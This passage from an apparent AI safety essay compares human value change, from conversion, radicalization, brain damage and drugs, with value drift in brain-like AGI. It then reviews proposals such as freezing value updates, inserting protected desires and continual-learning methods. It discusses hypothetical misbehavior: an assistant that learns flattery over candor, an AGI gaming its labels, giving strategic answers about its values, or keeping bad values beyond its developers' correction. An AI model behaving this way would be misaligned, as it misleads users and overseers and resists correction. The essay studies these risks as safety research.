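People also misjudge how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, and compared the answers with data from eight panels covering 166,971 people in four countries. Respondents rated personality as more fixed than nearly everything else, including health, income and self-esteem. But average conscientiousness moved by a total of 1.91 standard deviations, counting every yearly rise and fall, which was more than self-esteem or life satisfaction. Of the 32 measures, the importance of religion was the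 closest to a value, and it moved least, by 0.97 standard deviations.

*The structure of intraindividual value change* reports that, in four longitudinal studies, people who came to care more about one value also came to care slightly more about compatible values and slightly less about conflicting ones. This resembles, in a milder form, the broad effects that narrow training can have on language models, though in humans the changes are at least predictable from Schwartz's circle.

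All of these studies are poor at detecting rare, drastic changes. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a population takes on completely new values at random while everyone else stays exactly the same. The correlation then falls from 1 to $1-f$. If one person in a hundred changed this way, it would fall to 0.99, a drop too small for any of these surveys to distinguish from noise. Leijen and colleagues did look at individuals, correlating each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, a quarter of people were below 0.47, and one person scored −0.97, an almost perfect reversal. Some people with low correlations may have changed profoundly, while others may have rated all nine values about equally, so that small inconsistencies in their ratings reshuffled the order.

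The evidence is also thin. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out that most research on adult values compares people of different ages at a single point in time, and that the few studies that follow individuals mostly last three months to three years. The longer panel studies were done in the Netherlands and Germany in peacetime. People who join an armed group or develop dementia are probably among the first to stop filling in questionnaires, so learning about abrupt change requires studies that look for it.

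### Religious conversion

The best way to study conversion is to measure people before anyone knows who will convert. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) measured 455 non-Christians, 46 of whom became Christians within three years. Neither personality nor values at the start predicted who would convert, although people who thought there was only one true religion were more likely to. The study then compared the converts with 92 similar people who had been Christians all along and 92 who never became believers. Several of the converts' personal values and their symptoms of stress and anxiety had changed, but their personalities had not. With only 46 converts, the study could easily have missed small changes in personality, and its conversion rate of one in ten over three years can't be used to estimate how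 often people convert in general.

People who leave a religion can have different values before they leave. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) followed believers for three years in *Psychological changes during faith exit*. According to Christian Jarrett's summary for the British Psychological Society, those who left had tended to start out valuing conformity, tradition and benevolence less, and self-direction, pleasure and power more. A survey taken only after they left would have made these values look like effects of losing faith.

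Most famous accounts of sudden conversion were given after the event. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca use the term "quantum change" for a transformation that is vivid, surprising, benevolent and permanent. Some of their cases are insights, and others are mystical experiences in which the person feels acted on by a greater power. In their book *Quantum Change* (2001), more than four out of five participants recalled being taken completely by surprise, and most could still give the date and time, although the events had happened an average of eleven years earlier.

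The reported changes in values were very large. In Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012), participants ranked 50 values by how much each had mattered to them before and after the change. Spirituality rose from the bottom third to first for men and third for women. Men ranked achievement, fame, power and comfort much lower afterwards, and women did the same with fitting in, safety and self-control.

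But participants supplied the "before" ranking from memory, years later, and people who believe they were transformed for the better have every reason to remember their old selves as worse than they were. Participants also selected themselves. Miller and C'de Baca found them through a local newspaper request for stories of unexpected transformation, which would not attract people whose transformation had soon worn off. Miller mentions a ten-year follow-up, published in 2004, but a follow-up can only check whether the new values last, not what the old ones were.

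Even a sincere convert's behavior may lag well behind their new values. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who wrote "Amazing Grace", made several more slaving voyages after the experience that inspired the hymn. Other converts reported that they still lost their temper, procrastinated or took their families for granted. This fits the finding from prospective research that conversion leaves personality largely unchanged.

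At least one story would be hard to explain by reward learning alone. A woman told the researchers that she heard a voice, stopped drinking that day and never wanted a drink again. Under the temporal-difference rule, a craving should fade over many unrewarded occasions. If her memory is accurate, a new belief may have changed what drinking meant to her, so the thought of a drink no longer matched the concept her desire was attached to. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody measured her cravings at the time.

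### Radicalization and its reversal

Radicalization can turn an ordinary person into someone willing to kill civilians, and one influential theory holds that it does this without creating any new basic desire. Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* that everyone wants to matter and be respected. Humiliation, the threat of it or a chance of glory arouses this desire. An ideology then presents violence as the way to satisfy it, and a circle of comrades makes the ideology convincing. As commitment grows, competing goals such as family, comfort and survival lose their influence. A former member of the Tamil Tigers' suicide squad said, "Family and relationships are forgotten in that place."

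In brain-like AGI terms, the reward function stays the same. The world model acquires a new belief about what leads to significance, and the learned values that normally hold the person back become weaker. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism*, which restates the theory, compares the process to hunger, which can drive people to steal when they see no accepted way to get food.

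The evidence for this account is weaker than its popularity suggests. Kruglanski and colleagues surveyed detained Tamil Tigers and found that those who had recently felt more anger, shame and insignificance were more likely to have taken part in violence. But the questions covered only the past few weeks, which the respondents had spent in detention, after the violence. In other experiments, students who circled the word "we" in a text were less afraid of death than students who circled "I". Psychologists have had a lot of trouble replicating effects like this.

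The theory also does not predict who will become violent. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* concentrates on twelve factors that correlated at 0.33 to 0.52 with people's stated willingness to use violence. Even the strongest factor accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in what people say, and only a minority of those who endorse extremist beliefs go on to commit violence. According to *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings*, many factors gained or lost their statistical connection with terrorist violence depending on whether researchers measured them before or after radicalization began.

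People also leave violent groups. A lieutenant of the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines left because he was sick of its kidnappings and missed his family and profession. But someone can give up violence without giving up the values behind it. One former member of the Basque group ETA said that his view of the armed struggle "hasn't changed in the least" but that he had done his fair share. Someone who judged him only by his conduct would have thought he had reformed.

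The largest test of deliberately reversing extremist views took place in Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state until the army defeated them in 2009. The government detained thousands of people as former members and put many through a rehabilitation program with job training, counseling and mentors from the Tamil community. David Webber and colleagues (2018) compared 490 detainees in the full program with 111 who had a minimal version. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that over a year, support for violent extremism fell further in the full program. Participants who stayed in touch with other former fighters were more extreme than the rest. In a second study, 179 former fighters expressed less extreme views than 144 Tamils who had never joined the Tigers.

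Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, an article by a Tamil advocacy organization, raises serious objections to the study. Detention center staff were present while detainees answered the questions, and two of the study's authors had worked with the program. United Nations investigators reported torture and sexual violence at several of the centers. Many detainees had only slight connections with the Tigers, because the army had warned people in the camps to give themselves up if they had spent "even a day" with the group. The government itself considered only 1,351 of the about 12,000 detainees to have been leaders or heavily involved in operations.

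Despite these objections, the result still shows a difference in how people answered. Detainees in both groups had reason to sound moderate, so fear alone might not explain the difference between them, but a year of classes could also have taught the first group what the staff wanted to hear. The comparison with other Tamils has no measurement from before the program, and former detainees who were still under surveillance had more to lose by sounding extreme. The program may still have changed people's values, but Kruglanski and colleagues, reporting early results from the same program, cautioned that even a real change might not last after detainees returned home.

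### Brain injury and disease

Conversion and radicalization work through learning, but brain damage can change a person's conduct without any learning and can leave their knowledge largely intact.

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant and respected family man. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large benign tumor and parts of both frontal lobes, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which sits just above the eyes. Afterward his memory was normal and his IQ was well above average. Yet he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, lost one job after another, divorced twice, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested his social and moral reasoning, he did at least as well as healthy people.

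Damasio's explanation is that EVR could work out what was good but didn't feel drawn to it. His group found that patients with similar brain damage had almost no skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, when they looked at disturbing pictures. They could still describe what was disturbing about them. The surgery seems to have damaged the connection between what EVR knew and what he chose. He had not become malicious, and nothing indicates that he wanted new things.

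The same damage in infancy does more harm. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who developed normally, but both lied and stole, ignored punishment and felt little guilt. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral questions like much younger children. Two cases cannot settle much, but they suggest that a person needs this part of the brain to acquire moral knowledge, and that an adult who already has that knowledge can keep it after the damage.

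The best evidence that such a change can be reversed comes from a 40-year-old teacher whom Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described in 2003. He began to collect child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong and tried to hide it. After his conviction, doctors found a tumor pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex. The urges went away when surgeons removed it, came back within about a year along with the tumor, and went away again after a second operation. The timing makes coincidence unlikely, but it is much less clear whether the tumor created a desire or only weakened his control over one he already had. Burns and Swerdlow favored a loss of impulse control. He had been interested in pornography since his teens, though he said he had never before been interested in children.

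Cases like these reach the journals because they are startling, so we can't tell from them how often such damage changes people's values. Clinics that see many patients with one disease can give a better estimate. Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and its behavioral form often takes away tact and empathy while memory is still fairly good. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) reviewed the records of 2,397 patients at a California memory clinic. Criminal behavior had appeared during the illness in 37% of those with the behavioral form, compared with 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Typical offenses were theft, traffic violations and trespassing. Changes in political or religious outlook seem to be rarer. The neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) found a dramatic change in outlook, dress or sense of self in 7 of 72 patients with frontotemporal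 dementia, and in 6 of the 7 the disease had mainly affected the right frontal lobe. These patients do not recover. The disease also eventually affects judgment, emotion and self-control together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed first.

Michael Ferguson and colleagues (2024) looked for a brain network linked to religious fundamentalism. They gave a questionnaire on fundamentalism to 106 Vietnam veterans with head wounds and 84 other patients with brain lesions. Scores were higher when the damage affected a network that includes parts of the right frontal and parietal lobes. But the patients answered only after their injuries, so some may have held the same beliefs before they were injured.

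The case of Phineas Gage, the most famous patient, is a reason to be careful with such stories. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his head. He survived, but his doctor wrote that the responsible foreman had become so fitful and profane that his friends found him "no longer Gage". Textbooks describe him as a drifter who never recovered, but the historian Malcolm Macmillan has shown that Gage spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job that required punctuality, planning and some patience with passengers. The doctor's description probably fits only the first few years. If so, Gage relearned much of what he had lost, perhaps with the help of a strict routine.

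### Drugs that change learning from reward

Studies of drugs have proper comparison groups. People with Parkinson's disease have too little of the chemical messenger dopamine, and many take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors in its place. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behavior and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of those not taking one. The drugs probably more than double the risk, but most people who take them develop none of these problems.

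The change usually reverses. In a small follow-up study by Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008), 12 patients stopped their agonist or greatly reduced the dose, and about two years later 10 of them no longer had a diagnosable disorder.

A common explanation is that dopamine agonists change how patients learn. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries something like the bracketed term in the temporal-difference rule, the gap between the new estimate of a value and the old one. Dopamine rises when things go better than expected and dips when they go worse. An agonist keeps the receptors active during the dips, so the patient learns less from disappointment. Michael Frank and colleagues (2004) found evidence for this in a laboratory task. Patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off it learned better from bad outcomes.

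A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a bet wins 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6, so it loses 0.2 on average. A learner with the ordinary rule ends up with a learned value $V$ of about −0.2 and avoids the bet. Now let disappointments count for only half as much. The value settles where the expected upward and downward corrections cancel:

$$0.4\,(1 - V) = 0.5 \times 0.6\,(1 + V)$$

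The solution is $V \approx 0.14$, so the learner now assigns a positive value to a bet that loses money on average, although the rewards and odds are unchanged. If disappointments regain their full weight, $V$ drifts back to −0.2, much as most patients recover after they stop the drug. The real disorders are surely more complicated, and the model does not explain why most patients don't develop them. But in the model, values drift because the learning algorithm changes, which is a separate cause from rewards, knowledge and reflection.

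### What carries over to an AI

Each case ends with a person doing things she would once have rejected, which makes the cases look more alike than they are. The table sorts them by what most likely changed. It leaves out Gage and the work on fundamentalism because the evidence there is not enough to tell what changed.

| Cause | What most likely changed | How fast | Did knowledge survive? | Did it reverse? |
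|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Beliefs first, then some learned values | Minutes to years | Yes | Some people leave |
| Radicalization | Beliefs about means, and the strength of other goals | Usually gradual | Yes | Often in conduct, less clearly in values |
| EVR's surgery | The effect of knowledge on choice | At once | Yes | No |
| Prefrontal damage in infancy | The ability to learn social values | Over childhood | Moral knowledge never fully developed | No |
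| Orbitofrontal tumor | Self-control, perhaps also desire | Months | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Empathy, judgment and self-control | Months to years | Only at first | No |
| Dopamine agonists | Learning from good and bad outcomes | Weeks to years | Yes | Usually, off the drug |

The Dutch panelists learned a great deal in twelve years, and most kept roughly the same priorities. This suggests that lifelong learning does not by itself make values unstable, and that a system that keeps learning need not end up with unrecognizable goals.

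A machine with the brain's learning algorithm would not necessarily have values as stable as a person's. The panels show that human values are stable in human circumstances, where innate drives mostly stay the same, the brain becomes less changeable after youth, and neighbors and employers notice odd behavior. People can also avoid experiences that they expect to change them. No study separates these influences, so nobody knows which of them a designer would have to copy.

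The human figures do not carry over to an AGI either. If an AGI thought fifty times as fast as a person, and if value drift depended on the amount of thinking, it would go through twelve human years' worth of drift in less than three months. Both conditions are guesses, but they illustrate why calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring how stable an AGI's values are. The AGI would probably also meet new situations faster than Dutch adults did between 2008 and 2020.

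EVR's case gives fairly strong support to a more worrying conclusion, that a good score on questions about right and wrong cannot establish what a system will do. He reasoned excellently about morality and still made terrible choices. Byrnes's design allows the same separation between the world model and the learned values. Surgery caused the separation in EVR, so his case does not show that ordinary learning would. It is closer to a hardware fault or a corrupted file that leaves the system as capable as before.

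The dopamine agonists are a better model for a software error. A programmer who got one setting of the learning rule slightly wrong could produce a system that knew the odds and had the reward function its designers intended, but gradually came to like bad bets. The human rates are a poor guide to how often that would happen, because whether a Parkinson's patient starts gambling depends on his dose, age and genes, whereas an error in the learning rule would be present in every machine that ran the code.

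Significance-quest theory transfers least to AGI. It concerns a need for respect that evolved in a social animal, and a system without that need might be indifferent to humiliation and martyrdom. Some argument or group of companions might redirect the system's other drives in a similar way, but the human research doesn't identify which drives to watch. The Sri Lankan researchers' difficulty does carry over. They asked people about their values in a place where the answers could affect when those people went home, and an AGI's answers could similarly affect what its developers do with it.

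## Stopping or slowing changes to values

If learning from reward pulls a system's values toward loopholes, its programmers could try switching that learning off. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes rules out switching off the world-model updates, because he thinks an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He considers switching off the value updates "less crazy". The system would then keep making discoveries and use them to pursue whatever it wanted when its values stopped changing.

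### A learning rate of zero

The simplest proposal is to set $\alpha$, the learning rate in the temporal-difference rule, to zero for every value in the system on some date. Statisticians use a similar technique called early stopping, in which they halt training once a model has captured the main pattern in its data, before it starts fitting the noise.

Whether stopping or slowing the updates helps depends on what the system learns first. Take the assistant whose users approve of 70% of its candid reports and 90% of its flattering ones. Suppose both values start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the assistant tries both kinds of report equally often. After $n$ tries of each, the values average $0.7\,(1-0.9^n)$ for candor and $0.9\,(1-0.9^n)$ for flattery. Flattery is ahead from the first try, so stopping the updates at any later point would leave an assistant that prefers flattery. Now suppose the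 programmers somehow start the value of candor at 1. It falls toward 0.7 while the value of flattery rises toward 0.9, and candor stays ahead for the first 17 tries of each. If the programmers stop the updates within that time, the assistant keeps its preference for candor.

Byrnes still doubts that a system would learn the good value first. In 2026 he predicted that seeming honest would be easier to learn than being honest. Another problem is that stopping changes to every value at once would end the updates that correct mistakes as well as those that create loopholes.

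Stopping the updates partway would also make the system harder to predict in one respect. A system that keeps updating moves toward maximizing its reward function, and people can at least read that function and ask which strategies would score well. If the updates stop early, the result may depend on the order of the system's experiences, or even on the random numbers that set its starting weights. Byrnes considers this a minor problem because people could still make some guesses.

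### Inserting a desire and protecting it

In 2023, Byrnes proposed making "human flourishing" an AGI's strongest desire before the updates stop. He called this a plan for "mediocre alignment" and claimed only that it might lead to a future better than the present.

He explains it by imagining someone whose hero announces that the moon is awesome. The fan starts gazing at the moon, collects moon-themed trading cards and would fiercely oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Only the value of one concept has changed, but this affects the many possible plans that include it.

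The programmers would wait until the AGI had learned the concept of human flourishing from human language. They would look for the internal activity that appears when, say, a character in a video talks about flourishing, and check that this activity represents flourishing itself and not somebody saying the words. Then they would set the value of that activity very high. They could then switch off value updates, but Byrnes thinks it more realistic to patch the updating code so that this desire can never fade and no other can become comparably strong. The timing is delicate because the edit has to come after the AGI understands the concept but before it is willing and able to resist.

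John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had proposed something similar in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "just retarget the search". He assumed that a capable AI would form an internal concept of some suitable target, such as what its user intends, and would develop a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach any goal it is given. With good enough tools for reading the network's internals, programmers could find both and make the concept the goal of the search. Wentworth thought they would probably have to do this repeatedly during training. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

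The essay *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* counts Byrnes's plan as one of the two most specific and practical it considers (a "tax" is the extra cost of making an AI safe). It also warns that plenty could go wrong, and that a promising but untested plan gives developers an excuse to push ahead. That worry seems to me to apply only partly to a plan this modest, but nobody can test the plan properly until there is a brain-like AGI to edit.

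Byrnes has become less hopeful. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he complains that inserting desires seems to clash with continuous learning, and that it would produce a kind of motivation unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. He used to treat this plan as separate from his preferred approach of designing a better reward function. He now sees the two as points on a spectrum from little value updating to a lot, and writes, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

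A more precise target might help, since much of the trouble comes from vague concepts like "flourishing". Byrnes associates this hope with the researcher Jeremy Gillen and does not think it is obviously doomed. But the concept would have to stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, and a powerful AGI would have to be safe while pursuing it single-mindedly. The concept would also have to be of some use in protecting the world from other, uncontrolled AIs. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all these conditions.

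### Updating only when a person is present

Human compassion may depend on stopping learning only at certain times. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brainstem has crude innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. When these detectors respond, the brain updates a learned model that recognizes people in one's thoughts. When nobody is there, the model's learning rate drops to zero, but it keeps working, so the thought of a distant stranger in pain can still set off a reaction.

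Suppose such a reaction has a strength of 1, and a person thinks about an absent friend twenty times. An ordinary learning system with a learning rate of 0.1 might treat each occasion as a false alarm, since no friend is in sight, and the reaction would fade to $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. With updates paused, it stays at 1. Byrnes thinks this is partly why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends.

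In 2025 he used the mechanism to help explain why he would refuse to vaporize a planet of aliens for a bubble tea. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) partly retracts this, saying he had wrongly come to associate paused updates with niceness in general. Pausing preserves any reaction, kind or not, and by itself it leads to "things like phobias and risk aversion". His refusal in the alien case depends on an innate reward that responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy. A programmer who copied the pause without that reward would get stable reactions but have no particular reason to expect them to be kind.

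The pause may also need regular interruptions. In the same essay, Byrnes considers whether decency can last without contact with real people, since people's behavior can deteriorate in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. He suspects, in his more pessimistic moments, that social reactions need occasional correction from actual people. More optimistically, he suggests that this need might come from some adjustable setting, which an AGI's designers could change. He leaves the question open.

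### Sensitive periods and molecular brakes

Byrnes's account of compassion is a hypothesis, but neuroscientists have direct evidence that brains restrict their own plasticity. A sensitive period, or critical period, is a stretch of development when a certain kind of experience changes the brain unusually easily. In the standard example, researchers cover one eye of a young animal, and its visual cortex reorganizes in favor of the open eye. Covering the eye after the period has ended has less effect (*Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, 2025).

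*Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* (2013) describes several "molecular brakes" that close the critical period in rodents. Perineuronal nets, which are meshes of protein and sugar, form around certain neurons. The Nogo receptor passes on inhibitory signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. A protein called Lynx1 affects the balance between excitation and inhibition in local circuits. When researchers lift these brakes, the adult visual cortex can reorganize again, so the adult brain still has the capacity for this kind of change but actively suppresses it.

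*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest experiment to a change in values. Mice learn to associate one type of bedding with company and another with being alone. Young mice come to prefer the bedding associated with company, but adults normally don't. The researchers gave adult males a single dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and tested them two days later. The 15 treated mice developed the preference ($p = 0.002$), while 17 mice given only salt water did not ($p = 0.67$).

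LSD, ketamine and ibogaine had the same effect, though for different lengths of time. The period had closed again within a week of a dose of ketamine. After psilocybin it was still open at two weeks but not at three, and after LSD it was open at three weeks but not at four. After ibogaine it was still open at four weeks, when the last test was done. The drugs whose effects last longer in people kept the period open longer. Raising the dose of LSD fiftyfold did not keep it open any longer.

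These drugs restored the mice's ability to learn a preference, but the preference itself came from the time they then spent with other mice. The treatment left the mice's learning about cocaine rewards unchanged, so a brain can apparently make one kind of value easier to change without affecting others. Updating an AGI's values selectively would require that kind of control. However, the groups were small, at 9 to 23 mice each, and a preference for a type of bedding is very different from a moral commitment.

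Experiments on fear show that the timing of a brake also matters. In rats under three weeks old, repeatedly playing a tone without the shock that used to follow it can erase the fear of the tone. In adults, the same treatment creates a second memory that competes with the fear. According to *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1* (2023), the fear can come back with time, after another shock or in different surroundings. *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* reports that an enzyme that dissolves perineuronal nets makes adult mice lose fear about as readily as young ones, but only if they receive it before they learn the fear. The nets seem to affect how durably the brain stores a memory, so an engineer who copied them might have to decide, before the system learned a value, how permanent that value should be.

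Byrnes thinks values rarely get stuck. He argues that a mouse that likes the smell of cheese will generally lose that liking fairly quickly if cheese stops following the smell. The fear research is consistent with this for behavior, but it also shows that an old association can survive after the behavior changes. A system built this way might therefore look corrected in one setting and relapse in another.

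### Reactions that block their own correction

Some learned reactions resist change even when there is plenty of evidence against them. The blogger Scott Alexander calls these "trapped priors" (a prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence), and his main example is a phobia of dogs. A phobic person locked in a room with a friendly Rottweiler may come out more afraid than before, because he panicked the whole time and his brain now has another terrible experience to associate with dogs.

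Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns to predict innate reactions such as physiological arousal, and that its predictions can also trigger those reactions. If it predicts arousal at the thought of a spider, the prediction can cause the arousal that confirms it. In his account, nothing in the brain supplies an independent signal that garden spiders are harmless.

A simple model shows how this can nearly stop learning. Let $P$ be the fear a person expects and $E$ the fear the situation deserves, and suppose that what he feels is a mixture, $kP + (1-k)E$. If he updates his expectation toward what he feels, the rule becomes

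$$P \leftarrow P + \alpha\,(1-k)\,(E - P)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 0$, he feels only as much fear as the situation warrants, and about seven harmless encounters halve the fear. With $k = 0.99$, it takes about 690 encounters, even though the learning rate is the same, because expectation overrides nearly all of the evidence. The model leaves out the worse possibility that panic adds to the fear. It does fit how therapists treat phobias, starting with pictures or a caged puppy, because a mild fear overrides less of the evidence.

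A brain-like AGI's values could stop changing in the same way, even if nobody set its learning rate to zero. This could protect a good value from misleading rewards, or a bad one from the programmers' attempts to correct it.

### Whether values can be separated from knowledge

All of these proposals assume that programmers can hold values still while knowledge changes. Suppose a system calculates the value of a situation from the features its world model recognizes in it:

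$$V_t(s) = w \cdot \phi_t(s)$$

The world model describes situation $s$ at time $t$ as a list of feature values, $\phi_t(s)$, and the weights $w$ determine how good or bad the system considers each feature. Stopping value updates fixes $w$, but $\phi_t$ keeps changing as the world model learns. Suppose one feature becomes active when people are thriving, and $w$ gives it a high weight. If further learning makes that feature also respond to people in a drugged stupor, the system will start to value the stupor, even though $w$ has not changed.

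The programmers could also fix $\phi$, but then they would have something close to a frozen model. They could instead retrain $w$ whenever the features changed, but that would expose the system to its flawed reward function again.

Researchers also disagree about how cleanly beliefs and desires could be separated. Byrnes expects them to be separate but connected structures in a brain-like AGI, while Wentworth expects a single large structure that contains both implicitly. The accountant EVR could still reason about right and wrong after surgery that severely impaired his decision-making, which is some evidence that the two are partly separate in humans.

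Skills are a harder test for Wentworth's plan. Much of AlphaZero's strength at chess came from learned estimates of how good a position was, which are values in the sense used here. One skeptic of the plan pointed out that shortcuts for finding winning moves would be little use to a program whose new goal was to have as many pawns as possible. The program would probably have to learn new ones. An AGI with a newly inserted goal could have the same problem, even if it understood the goal perfectly.

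Byrnes thinks that stopping value updates might make a system less capable, and that the size of the loss depends on how much the system relies on planning. A planner doesn't need to like recharging its battery, because it can work out that a flat battery would prevent it from helping anyone. But no real system can work out everything from scratch, so it also needs habits, which store the results of earlier planning as values attached to useful steps. He proposes letting the system keep learning such values while keeping them too weak to override the ones that matter for safety.

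That seems workable for any single habit, but less clearly so for many together. If values add up, a plan that satisfies four desires, each capped at 0.3, scores 1.2 and beats a plan that satisfies only the protected desire at 1. The programmers would need to limit the combined influence of everything the system had learned to like, which would tend to grow as the system learned more skills.

### Byrnes's two dilemmas

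In his 2026 essay, Byrnes reduces the problem to two related dilemmas. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" concerns an AGI that learns from labels marking things as good or bad, honest or dishonest. If the AGI keeps updating on the labels, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what its designers intended, and it will learn to game them. If it stops updating on them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

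The "value drift dilemma" is about whether designers should lock particular values into an AGI, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they don't, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth and build a system that may fail when the world no longer fits the terms in which they wrote the values down.

Slower updating does not avoid the choice. If the candid assistant had a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, flattery would still overtake candor, but after about 1,790 tries instead of 17. In the meantime, the assistant would be slower to correct values that had lost their meaning. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay made the similar point that a system can update too much and too little at once, even though those terms suggest a happy medium.

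Byrnes says he repeatedly rejected one approach because of one side of a dilemma, rejected the alternative because of the other side, and concluded that no solution existed. He now thinks this was a mistake, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. His tentative answer is to keep updating and leave values unlocked, as human societies already do. He would use the first such AGI mainly to think about the dangers of superintelligence and explain its findings to people, which would postpone some of the technologies most likely to strain its values. He also hopes it would use its foresight to preserve the values it cares about. He admits that postponement has limits, since hard philosophical thinking alone could upset an AGI's basic concepts.

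The human precedent is weaker than it seems, because when one person's values drift, billions of other people can still object, whereas Byrnes expects a single AGI to end up far more powerful than everyone else. One commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI would predict where a series of changes to itself was heading and refuse if it led to something like torture, but would otherwise defer to human feedback. The commenter warned that without that deference, the AI might defend some arbitrary concept it started with.

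Millidge argues that much of morality comes from culture, which strengthens the case against locking values. Values locked in a few centuries ago would probably have permitted slavery. Byrnes answers that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because their innate drives make them want to, so culture also shapes their values through reward. But on either account, someone whose values could no longer change might fully understand the case against slavery without ever coming to care about it.

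Millidge draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same view. He would rather see the world run by a being with the morals of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human, and he wants to turn the best moral ideas in human writing into values that an AI "feels viscerally". For truly unfamiliar situations, though, he knows of no general safeguard except freezing both the values and the concepts they rest on. Such a system could still learn new facts, but only by fitting them into the concepts it already had.

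## Protecting trained behavior in networks that keep learning

Nobody can yet test these proposals on a brain-like AGI. But researchers have spent decades developing methods to keep ordinary neural networks from losing old abilities as they learn new ones, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups applied these methods to the safety training of language models.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

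A neural network stores everything it has learned in shared weights. Training on a new task changes each weight to reduce the error on that task, even if an old task depended on the weight's previous value. This causes catastrophic forgetting, and safety training is as vulnerable to it as any other skill. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that ten fine-tuning examples can be enough to compromise safety training and that even harmless examples can weaken it.

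The opposite failure is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training image networks on a long series of equally hard tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and some did worse.

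A simulated ant-like robot showed the same problem when learning from reward. With a standard algorithm, its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the units in its network had gone dormant.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. It kept networks learning for as long as the experiments ran. Using it in a safety-critical system would require care, because a unit that matters only in rare emergencies might look unused and be reset.

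Those were small networks, but language models lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle they copied the model and measured how efficiently the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million weights, got worse at learning Vietnamese from the start. A model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh cycle. The largest, with 314 million, lasted longer but eventually declined. The delay grew more slowly than model size, so they think size alone is unlikely to prevent plasticity loss. They also found plasticity loss when the languages were mixed together throughout training. Leading models are thousands of times larger, though, and nobody has run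 this test on one.

Methods that reduce forgetting tend to make a network less able to learn, and methods that help it learn tend to make it forget more. This conflict is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network learns easily when its weights can change freely, but those changes also overwrite what it learned before. Fixing every weight would prevent forgetting but also stop all learning. Both forgetting and loss of plasticity, the ability to learn, are dangerous when they affect a system's values. A system that forgets its safety training may start to misbehave, and a system that has lost its plasticity may keep bad values that its developers can no longer correct.

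In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan suggests that a model that can tell from context which task it is doing could make more targeted changes to its weights, and so forget less.

### Penalties and rehearsal

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. After a network has learned a task, the method records the value of each weight, $\theta^*_i$. It also estimates $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's answers on that task are to a change in the weight. When the network trains on something new, it minimizes

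$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

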